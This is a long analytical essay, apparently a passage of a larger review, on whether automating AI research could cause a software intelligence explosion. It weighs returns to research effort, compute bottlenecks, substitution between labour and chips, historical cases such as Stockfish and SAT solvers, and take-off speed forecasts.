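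Loss is useful because, unlike most tests, it doesn't run out of hard questions. But it can't separate those two causes, and it leaves out everything a company does after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

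*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden fall. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could apply the human research it had stored up and use the chips it had accumulated to train several larger models in quick succession.

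This explanation fits the timing of the break very well. If it is right, the pace was unusually slow before February and has been unusually fast since, so the average over all four years, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the underlying trend. The sevenfold change would then mostly reflect when OpenAI's large training runs happened to succeed. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, and AI may have helped to solve the pretraining problems. But an AI-driven loop isn't needed to explain the data so far. Pachocki himself describes a burst of AI-assisted pretraining breakthroughs as a future possibility, perhaps as early as 2027.

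### The chips were multiplying too

Both companies' hardware was also growing throughout this period, so neither company's record is a test of algorithms alone. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on computation has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026.

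Some of the extra research labour also came from these chips. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Companies could therefore have run several times as many agents even without better algorithms.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outsiders have typically overestimated these figures.

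If outsiders overestimate training compute, they will underestimate how much of a model's ability comes from its algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains up to 2023 came mainly from ever larger training runs. Kaplan's figures also make it less likely that this is true of recent gains. But 10^26 is an upper limit, and it doesn't show how fast Anthropic's training runs were growing.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may have to spend heavily on experiments to find an algorithm that makes the final training run cheap. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending before going public. Neither spent most of its research compute on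 final training runs. A growing budget for experiments can therefore produce progress that looks purely algorithmic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% overlooks this. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but research compute also includes experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

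(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling labour would make progress 2.1 times as fast if compute stayed the same, and four times as fast if compute also quadrupled. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased compute in proportion to labour, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50%. The exponents roughly explain this result, since labour would account for 55% of the effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

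This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, not its records. Total spending can't settle the matter because it includes the chips that serve customers. Steady fourfold growth also wouldn't explain an acceleration by itself, since it was already supporting the earlier pace. Research compute would have to have grown faster than before. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to disclose how it allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. During METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

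### Would AI researchers run into fewer dead ends?

AI could also reduce the need for chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each AI model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same for every model, so a model couldn't do better just by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems.

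Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each problem. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at that time was only a quarter to a third as efficient as the top experts. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, a 2.3-fold reduction in the compute needed for experiments would help nearly as much as a year's growth in computing capacity at the current rate.

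An AI researcher that is 2.3 times as efficient would still run into dead ends. Suppose a team uses 100 hours of chip time to find an improvement, 10 on experiments that contribute to it and 90 on ones that lead nowhere. The AI researcher would need about 43 hours. If the same 10 hours are still necessary, the wasted time falls from 90 hours to 33, which is still 77% of the total. Where failure is more common, the wasted share barely changes. The developers of Stockfish 15 kept about 1.5% of the changes they tested, and choosing 2.3 times as well would have raised this to about 3.5%.

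A single improvement of this kind would speed up research without changing r, just as a constant share of dead ends leaves r unchanged. If AI kept getting better at choosing experiments, it could offset some of the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Ten months of rapid improvement on eight problems is too little evidence to show how long such improvement would last. It is also unclear how well the skill carries over to ideas that researchers can test only in very large training runs.

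Epoch AI published less favourable results the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's capabilities index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

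On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, often stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Opus 5.5 could still beat experts in *TasteVal*, perhaps because these weaknesses matter less when experiments give a clear answer. They matter more when someone has to decide whether a question is worth asking or whether an unexpected result means anything. The models also rated their own output above better work by people. An automated laboratory with the same bias could spend much of its chip time on its own mediocre ideas.

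## Comparing the cases: returns to effort and dependence on hardware

The six cases differ greatly in how much work each doubling of efficiency took. Most of the person-year figures in the table are rough guesses and could be several times too high or too low.

| Case | Gain | Person-years per doubling | Dead ends | r | Hardware meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024–2026 | 33-fold | About 0.6 since January 2025 | Counted only if they led to a record | No reliable estimate | Fixed |
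| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | About 32-fold | About 36, at Stockfish 15's rate | All failed tests counted | 0.83 (0.5 to 1.1) | Desktop processors 8 times as fast |
| Solvers, about 2000–2020 | SAT 20-fold, linear 9-fold | 100 to 500 for SAT | Mostly unknown | SAT 3.5, linear 1.1 | About 20 times as fast |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 215 (50 to 1,100) | Guessed | 0.4 to 2.0 | Training runs grew 4- to 5-fold a year |
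| Algorithms found by AI, 2025–2026 | 1% off Gemini's training time | 5 to 23, if such gains continued | Mostly cost chip time, not people's time | None | Fixed for the measured gain |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast | Unknown (about 800 in 2024) | In payrolls, but AI now does much of the work | None published | Capacity grew about 2.6-fold a year |

None of these fields has run out of improvements. Progress on linear programming solvers slowed sharply after 2001, and the speedrun stalled for several months in 2025, but neither stopped for good. Most counts of human effort are probably too low, because they leave out some failed attempts or upstream work.

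Several of the estimates of r are close to 1, including the 0.95 for OpenAI. The estimate for SAT solvers is higher, but it probably assumes too much progress. The agreement doesn't mean much, because the estimate for linear programming started from a range centred on 1 and there was too little data to move it far.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates r at about 1 for AI companies, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. The estimate leaves out the chips that run AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting those agents as research effort would lower r, unless efficiency had also started to improve faster.

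The number of person-years per doubling varies much more than r does, partly because some counts include more upstream work than others. The time and computing needed to test an idea also matter. A speedrun contestant can test one in minutes on a single chip, a Stockfish developer needs tens of thousands of games, and an AI company may need a series of larger and larger training runs. But needing many person-years per doubling doesn't imply a low r. If researchers working in parallel don't slow each other down, an automated field accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, whether the last one took 1 person-year or 800.

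Even 800 person-years would be little work for an automated laboratory. The 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI could in theory run would do 80,000 person-years of work a day and finish 800 in about 15 minutes. Nobody expects training to become twice as efficient that quickly, because the researchers would have to test their ideas and would all be sharing the same chips.

### How much of the gain needed better hardware?

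In two of the cases, about half of the software gain would have appeared without new hardware. Newer SAT solvers solved 37 more problems than old ones on a 1999 computer, and 74 more on a 2019 computer. By Forethought's figures, the efficiency of language models doubled about seven times at a fixed training size, and about 14 times when training runs could grow. Stockfish depended less on new hardware, at least between 2013 and 2021, when its gain was nearly the same on slow and fast computers.

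These comparisons use finished programs, so they show how well a 2019 solver runs on a 1999 computer, but not whether anyone could have invented that solver using only 1999 computers. The second question matters more for a take-off on fixed hardware, and its answer depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists would describe this with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Here the output is research effort, E in the growth equation, and the inputs are labour, L, and research compute, K:

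E = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight on compute is γ (gamma), and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose a company's labour and compute have equal weights, and it multiplies its labour without buying chips. The table shows the factor by which its research effort grows. If λ is 1, meaning researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the pace of progress rises by the same factor.

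| Relationship between labour and compute | ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | Infinite | 50 | 500,000 | None |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| Mild complements | −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| Strong complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Perfect complements | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If labour and chips were perfect substitutes, researchers could work out by reasoning anything they could learn from an experiment. If labour and chips were perfect complements, every idea would need its own experiment, so extra researchers would only lengthen the queue for chips. In the Cobb-Douglas case, which lies between these two, each doubling of labour raises effort by 41%, no matter how many doublings came before.

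Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need in order to keep accelerating:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple growth equation.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, effort hits a ceiling. Progress then keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

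### Correcting r for a fixed stock of chips

Ho and Whitfill applied the Cobb-Douglas condition to their own estimates of r, with a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on labour. If better algorithms double the number of AI researchers and the chips stay the same, research effort rises by only 26% (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). The uncorrected r must therefore be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

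None of their estimates is that high. The estimate based on OpenAI's staff and spending falls from 0.95 to 0.32, and those based on published papers fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

The weight of two thirds comes from OpenAI's budget for 2024, when it spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, making compute 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill estimate that counting only research staff, but including their pay in stock and a wider range of research costs, would raise compute's share to about 75%, so they chose a figure in between. Even with a weight of 59%, their highest estimate would be about 0.8.

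We can infer these weights from a company's budget if the company spends its money well. If an extra dollar of chips brought more progress than an extra dollar of salaries, the company would move money into chips until an extra dollar brought the same progress on either. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. But companies may misjudge which input brings more progress, and they may be unable to hire good researchers as fast as they can buy chips.

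The weight also varies widely between fields. By METR's figures, one speedrun contributor's 18 records cost about $65,000 in labour and $3,000 to $4,000 in computing. Compute was about 5% of the total, so the correction would hardly change r. When AI agents attempted the same task, experiments made up most of the cost.

### What the laboratories' budgets show

Cobb-Douglas is an assumption about how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

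The method relies on the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay over this period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. If they are strong complements, that ratio should have changed little, because extra chips would have been little use without extra people.

Companies did use far more compute per researcher, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, companies use six times as much compute per researcher when its price halves relative to wages. An explosion would then need only an uncorrected r above 1.

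But a company training larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the company's main training runs. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because training runs had grown so much. If companies could replace experiments with thinking, they should have shifted their spending towards researchers, but they didn't. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

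The same 27 observations suggest that compute is hardly a bottleneck when raw compute is the measure, but an absolute one when the measure allows for the size of training runs. There is some reason to prefer the second result, because this adjustment shouldn't have changed the estimate much if raw compute were the right measure.

The second result has worse data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, which is a serious problem for a study of how companies changed that number. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, cites a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and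 development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

The first result isn't very stable either. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces σ to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently gives a σ of 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but under their own conditions a σ of 0.89 would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find.

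The study is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for settling it. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

### Could researchers have found past improvements in small experiments?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tried to answer this question from the history of language models. The team looked through successive versions of GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek for improvements that developers had kept using, then tested some of them on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

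Three improvements worked well even at this size: a way to keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range, a way to represent each token's position, and a faster method of computing attention. Together they made training 3.5 times as efficient. Improvements that depend on large amounts of computation, mainly the transformer and methods derived from it, have brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Josephson estimates that these account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

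One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models that weren't short of memory, so the benefit wasn't obvious. It became important once models had grown. If hardware had stopped improving in 2019, researchers would have had little reason to adopt it.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a company can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 31 million on more powerful chips. But the methods that saved the most chip-hours work best in large models, so DeepSeek still needed a lot of computation to benefit from them.

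The 99% describes improvements whose full benefit appears only in large training runs, but researchers may still be able to discover some of them in smaller runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at a small scale, so a researcher with modest hardware could have seen that it was better, though not how much better it would become. Josephson also sorted the improvements mostly by reading earlier studies, and didn't test them at several sizes.

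Tom Davidson, one of the main defenders of the idea that an explosion is possible, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. For instance, they might train a new design at five small sizes and see whether its advantage grows with size. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, so these experiments can't have been an absolute bottleneck.

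Josephson replies that what counts as a small experiment has changed. One that uses a few hundred modern chips is small next to a frontier training run, but would have been enormous a few years ago. The leading companies' budgets have also grown with their training runs, so each company may have been able to run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if the world as a whole could not.

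Extrapolation also has a mixed record, as Kaplan's mistaken rule for choosing a model's size showed. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but the bottleneck remains if that factor stays at a thousand. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

### Experiments also get cheaper

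A stronger reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Labour and the number of experiments then both double. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ. The threshold therefore returns to an uncorrected r of 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

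This works only if the savings apply to experiments as much as to running AI researchers, and only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay useful. If the company uses the savings to train more capable models, and needs experiments at the new level of ability, each experiment takes as many chips as before. The company could avoid this for a while by making models of the same ability more and more efficient, building up a huge workforce of AI researchers, and only then training a more capable model.

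Among the six cases, the speedrun comes closest to this strategy.

 

### The case for a ceiling

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped produce the estimate of r for Stockfish, don't think an intelligence explosion is plausible, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They do, however, expect AI eventually to make the economy double every year or two.

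The most precise version of the sceptical case comes from a post that Davidson quotes, published by Epoch AI, where both used to work. Nobody has a good estimate of how well labour can replace compute in AI research, so the post uses estimates from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which makes them strong complements. If the same elasticity held for labour and compute in AI research, and the two had equal weights, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold.

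That speed wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. If β is 1, a laboratory that started at six times the old pace would return to it once efficiency had risen sixfold. This may be why Epoch AI expected an explosion to fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement.

The argument rests partly on evidence that doesn't involve factories. The leading companies spend more of their research budgets on compute than on people, and the largest gains in language models have grown with the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu found no substitution between labour and compute when they analysed frontier-sized experiments. Each piece of evidence is weak, but they all suggest that labour alone would make only limited progress.

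Davidson's main objection is that a manufacturing estimate is weak evidence about AI research. Manufacturing studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a take-off would involve changes of many thousandfold. They also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. If that is right, raising everyone to that level would be enough to reach the sixfold ceiling.

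Estimates of substitution also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need years to reorganise, but AI researchers might need only days. Davidson therefore expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, and thinks compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. That seems slightly optimistic. With a thousand times as much labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if ρ were 0, but only about 10 times as fast if ρ were −0.2.

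Davidson also argues that only one route to better AI, such as better data or better use of existing models, needs to avoid the bottleneck. This holds if the routes are alternatives. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case where training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one. If each part accounts for half the cost, eliminating the cost of one only doubles efficiency, and progress then stalls.

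### Greenblatt's slow researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to the ceiling itself. He imagines a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times slower than other people. The same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up this company's progress only a few times, but real companies already outpace Bob by far more than that.

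This doesn't quite refute the formula, because the two inputs wouldn't have equal weights in Bob's company. Bob couldn't use the chips he already had, so labour would be the bottleneck and adding more would help enormously. Today's researchers ask for more chips, which suggests that compute already limits them to some extent.

Greenblatt's better argument is historical. The computation available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless by now, yet companies still pay a great deal for both. This is good evidence against a low ceiling based on raw compute, but much weaker evidence if the ceiling depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments, which has grown far less.

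Greenblatt also imagines a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think at a tenth of the speed and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would probably progress much more slowly, perhaps at a tenth of OpenAI's pace. He argues that a company with faster and better researchers than OpenAI's should then progress much faster, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of speed and skill ran out at exactly the present human level.

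Greenblatt also tried to calculate whether an explosion is feasible. He assumed that algorithms were improving about 3.5-fold a year, while compute was growing fourfold and labour 1.6-fold, after adjusting labour for duplicated work and less able recruits. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

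From these figures, Greenblatt calculated that doubling labour would make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast, which is above the threshold of 2 for sustaining an explosion. Under more pessimistic assumptions, in which a tenth of the compute made researchers three times as slow, the figure was 1.56, which is below the threshold. He put the chance that an explosion is feasible at roughly 50%.

A reader then found a mistake in the method, and Greenblatt agreed. He had compared a year's total growth in algorithms with a year's total growth in inputs, so using six months instead would have changed the answer. Comparing growth rates avoids this problem. With the same assumptions, this gives an r of 1.5, or 0.9 after the correction for fixed compute. The pessimistic version gives about 0.7. The 0.9 and 0.7 estimates are both below the threshold of 1.

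Greenblatt nevertheless raised his estimate to about 60%, mainly because better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable. Davidson had suggested that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency might be worth about two doublings of labour. That would raise the 0.9 to 1.8, well above the threshold, but Ho and Whitfill's corrected 0.32 to only about 0.6. The value of more capable researchers therefore matters as much as the compute bottleneck, and there is even less data on it.

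### Measuring the effect of better models

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to estimate this value from reports by people who work with AI. By its figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, progress keeps accelerating only if research productivity doubles each time efficiency doubles, which works out to a gain of about 15% per point.

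Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised research productivity by about 9%, so a doubling of efficiency has made research only about 1.5 times as productive. By this estimate, AI progress isn't yet accelerating without growing inputs, though the effect of each point has been rising.

The 9% comes mainly from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which tend to be too high. The figure also comes from a period when people still did much of the research, so full automation could raise it a lot. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, economists who helped write the paper, say in a 2026 note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

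A growing supply of hardware would make an acceleration easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. But that result depends on a richer economy paying for more research and more chips, so it doesn't show that software alone could do the same.

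### Experiments that would settle it

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill have proposed randomising compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

Such a trial would have to change the amounts of labour or compute greatly. With equal weights, doubling a team's labour would raise its research effort by 50% if labour and compute were perfect substitutes, 41% under Cobb-Douglas and 38% if they were strong complements. No realistic trial could distinguish the last two. With 100 times as much labour, the increases would be 50-fold, 10-fold and 3.9-fold, and even a small trial might show the difference.

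A company could expand a research team 100-fold with AI agents, but not with people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour mainly because it is cheaper, but the wider range of possible team sizes may be the greater advantage. The agents would need to be good enough to stand in for researchers, or the trial would measure their weaknesses instead of the effect of the chip shortage.

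The paper's easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could improve on Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, but they would not reveal whether there is a ceiling, because a doubling is too small a change to show one.

A separate experiment could test whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. Researchers at an AI company would use only small training runs to predict which of, say, 50 new methods would help a much larger model, then try all 50 at full size. Repeating this as the models grew would show whether the smallest reliable experiment stayed the same size or grew in proportion. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute would be the better guide to a take-off if the size stayed the same, and their estimate for frontier-sized experiments would be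 better if it grew in proportion.

Only a few companies could afford the large runs, but they must already have years of records showing which small-scale results held up in bigger models. Publishing the success rate for each size of experiment would answer much of the question without new training.

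## How fast a take-off from algorithms alone would be

Past research effort is recorded in person-years, so estimating how fast a take-off would be in calendar time requires an assumption about how well researchers work in parallel.

Suppose a company wants an efficiency gain that would take 1,000 human researchers five years, and it replaces them with a million equally able AI researchers. If λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth equation, is 1, then 1,000 times as many researchers work 1,000 times as fast, and the gain takes a little under two days. In general, it takes five years divided by 1,000^λ, which is much longer when λ is lower.

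| How research speed grows with labour | λ | Time with 1 million AI researchers | Time with 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | About 2 days | About 2 hours |
| With the square root | 0.5 | About 8 weeks | About 13 days |
| With the cube root | 0.33 | About 6 months | About 10 weeks |

In the square-root case, the million AI researchers do about 158,000 person-years of work in eight weeks, 32 times as much as the human team would have needed. The extra work goes into duplicated effort and coordination. So dividing the person-years behind a past gain by the size of an AI workforce gives far too short a time.

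Stockfish has the best data of the cases with a measured λ, and Erdil and colleagues estimate its λ at 0.39. With that value, a million AI researchers would take about four months to achieve the five-year gain. But the number of Stockfish tests never rose a thousandfold in a short time, so nobody knows whether λ would stay the same with such a rapid increase.

Making AI researchers think faster helps more than adding more of them. Suppose 900 AI systems working at human speed replace each researcher, and λ is 0.5. Research then goes 30 times as fast, and the five-year gain takes two months. If 30 systems thinking 30 times as fast replace each researcher instead, research goes about 164 times as fast, and the gain takes 11 days. The total amount of thinking is the same, but with fewer systems working in parallel, they get in each other's way less. Experiments wouldn't run faster, though, so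 a compute bottleneck could lengthen these times.

### How many AI researchers could a company run?

The figure of 20 million is Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI. They think the true number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to this work, which would leave none for its customers. The company would be able to run fewer copies if a system had to think for longer than today's models to match an expert.

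Even a tenfold error in the size of the workforce matters less than the value of λ. In the cube-root case, a workforce of 2 million would take only about twice as long as one of 20 million. Moving from the square-root case to the cube-root case would make the workforce of 20 million take five times as long.

### Seventeen months to tenfold progress

Chan and colleagues also estimate how long a fully automated laboratory would take to reach ten times today's pace of progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

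A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work and that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, reaching tenfold speed takes 12 doublings of efficiency and about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes 24 doublings and nearly four years. Those 24 doublings would raise efficiency about 17-million-fold, and the laboratory might reach the limits of its hardware before completing them.

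The forecast is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace, as if replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers made no immediate difference. If automation made the first doubling eight times as fast, every later doubling would be eight times as fast too.

The forecast's most serious weakness is that it also ignores shortages of chips and data. Ho and Whitfill corrected the same estimates of r for a fixed stock of chips, and the highest corrected estimate was 0.6. Even at that value, progress would slow after automation and never reach ten times its starting speed.

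### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts at the moment when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's chips stay fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens next many times, drawing these quantities at random from wide ranges:

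- The initial speed-up. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort. After an adjustment for scarce chips and for smarter AI, r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. There is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.
- The room left for improvement. Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily to zero along the way.
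- The penalty for working in parallel, which matters less than the other three.

They put the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and into four months at about 40%. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% for one year and 10% for four months.

A "year of progress" includes the usual gains from growing computation, which Davidson and Houlden assume have produced half of recent progress. On fixed hardware, software has to produce all the gains, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. An eightfold speed-up in software progress that lasted a year would produce four years of AI progress, even without further acceleration. Much of the 60% comes from this initial jump, and less from AI repeatedly improving itself. Ten years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast on average,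 so in most cases progress would have to keep accelerating.

The evidence for the initial jump is thin. Five AI researchers guessed how much this workforce would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average implied 28 times.

Still, the median of 8 isn't extravagant, because Davidson and Houlden already assume that extra labour adds much less than proportionally. The company has 900 times as much research labour, and 8 is slightly less than the cube root of 900. The top of the range, 32, is slightly more than the square root.

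Their estimate of the room for improvement is even less certain. They guess that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and they add further gains for better data and learning methods. They call this a massive uncertainty and put little faith in their exact percentages. A take-off that ran its course would still transform the workforce. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about six years of progress could turn 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

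Even a laboratory that knew r exactly couldn't predict the date of its take-off precisely. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat improvements as random events that arrive faster as AI gets better. They prove that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time doesn't vanish as the take-off approaches. If a forecast of the remaining time could easily be wrong by 30% two years before take-off, it could be wrong by a similar percentage two months before.

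Li and colleagues also show that if the feedback might be only just strong enough for an explosion, the average waiting time is infinite, even if an explosion is certain eventually. This is because a few extremely slow cases dominate the average. Forecasters therefore have good reason to give medians or probabilities instead.

### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

For *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone if they had no help from AI and could improve only software. They allowed about 4 years to get from an AI that codes better than any human to one that matches the best humans at all AI research. They allowed another 19 years for an AI far better than any human researcher, and another 95 for general superintelligence.

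The whole sequence would take 118 years of human research. In the forecast, AI sped up the work more at every stage, so it took roughly a year. Forethought calculates that its own model gives about a 20% chance of a faster take-off than this.

The human-only times are useful because they indicate how much work remains, which an estimate of r doesn't. But they are guesses about work that nobody has done, and the longest, 95 years, is the hardest to check. Mowshowitz notes that the roughly twofold acceleration METR found in 2026 came several months earlier than in the scenario.

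The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since built a model that simulates software progress. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI has taken over the coding, the speed of take-off depends mainly on whether research taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it is especially valuable to a company that can't buy more chips. On this view, the rapid gains in *TasteVal* make a fast take-off look more likely, though they cover less than a year.

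### Could it take only a few hundred person-years?

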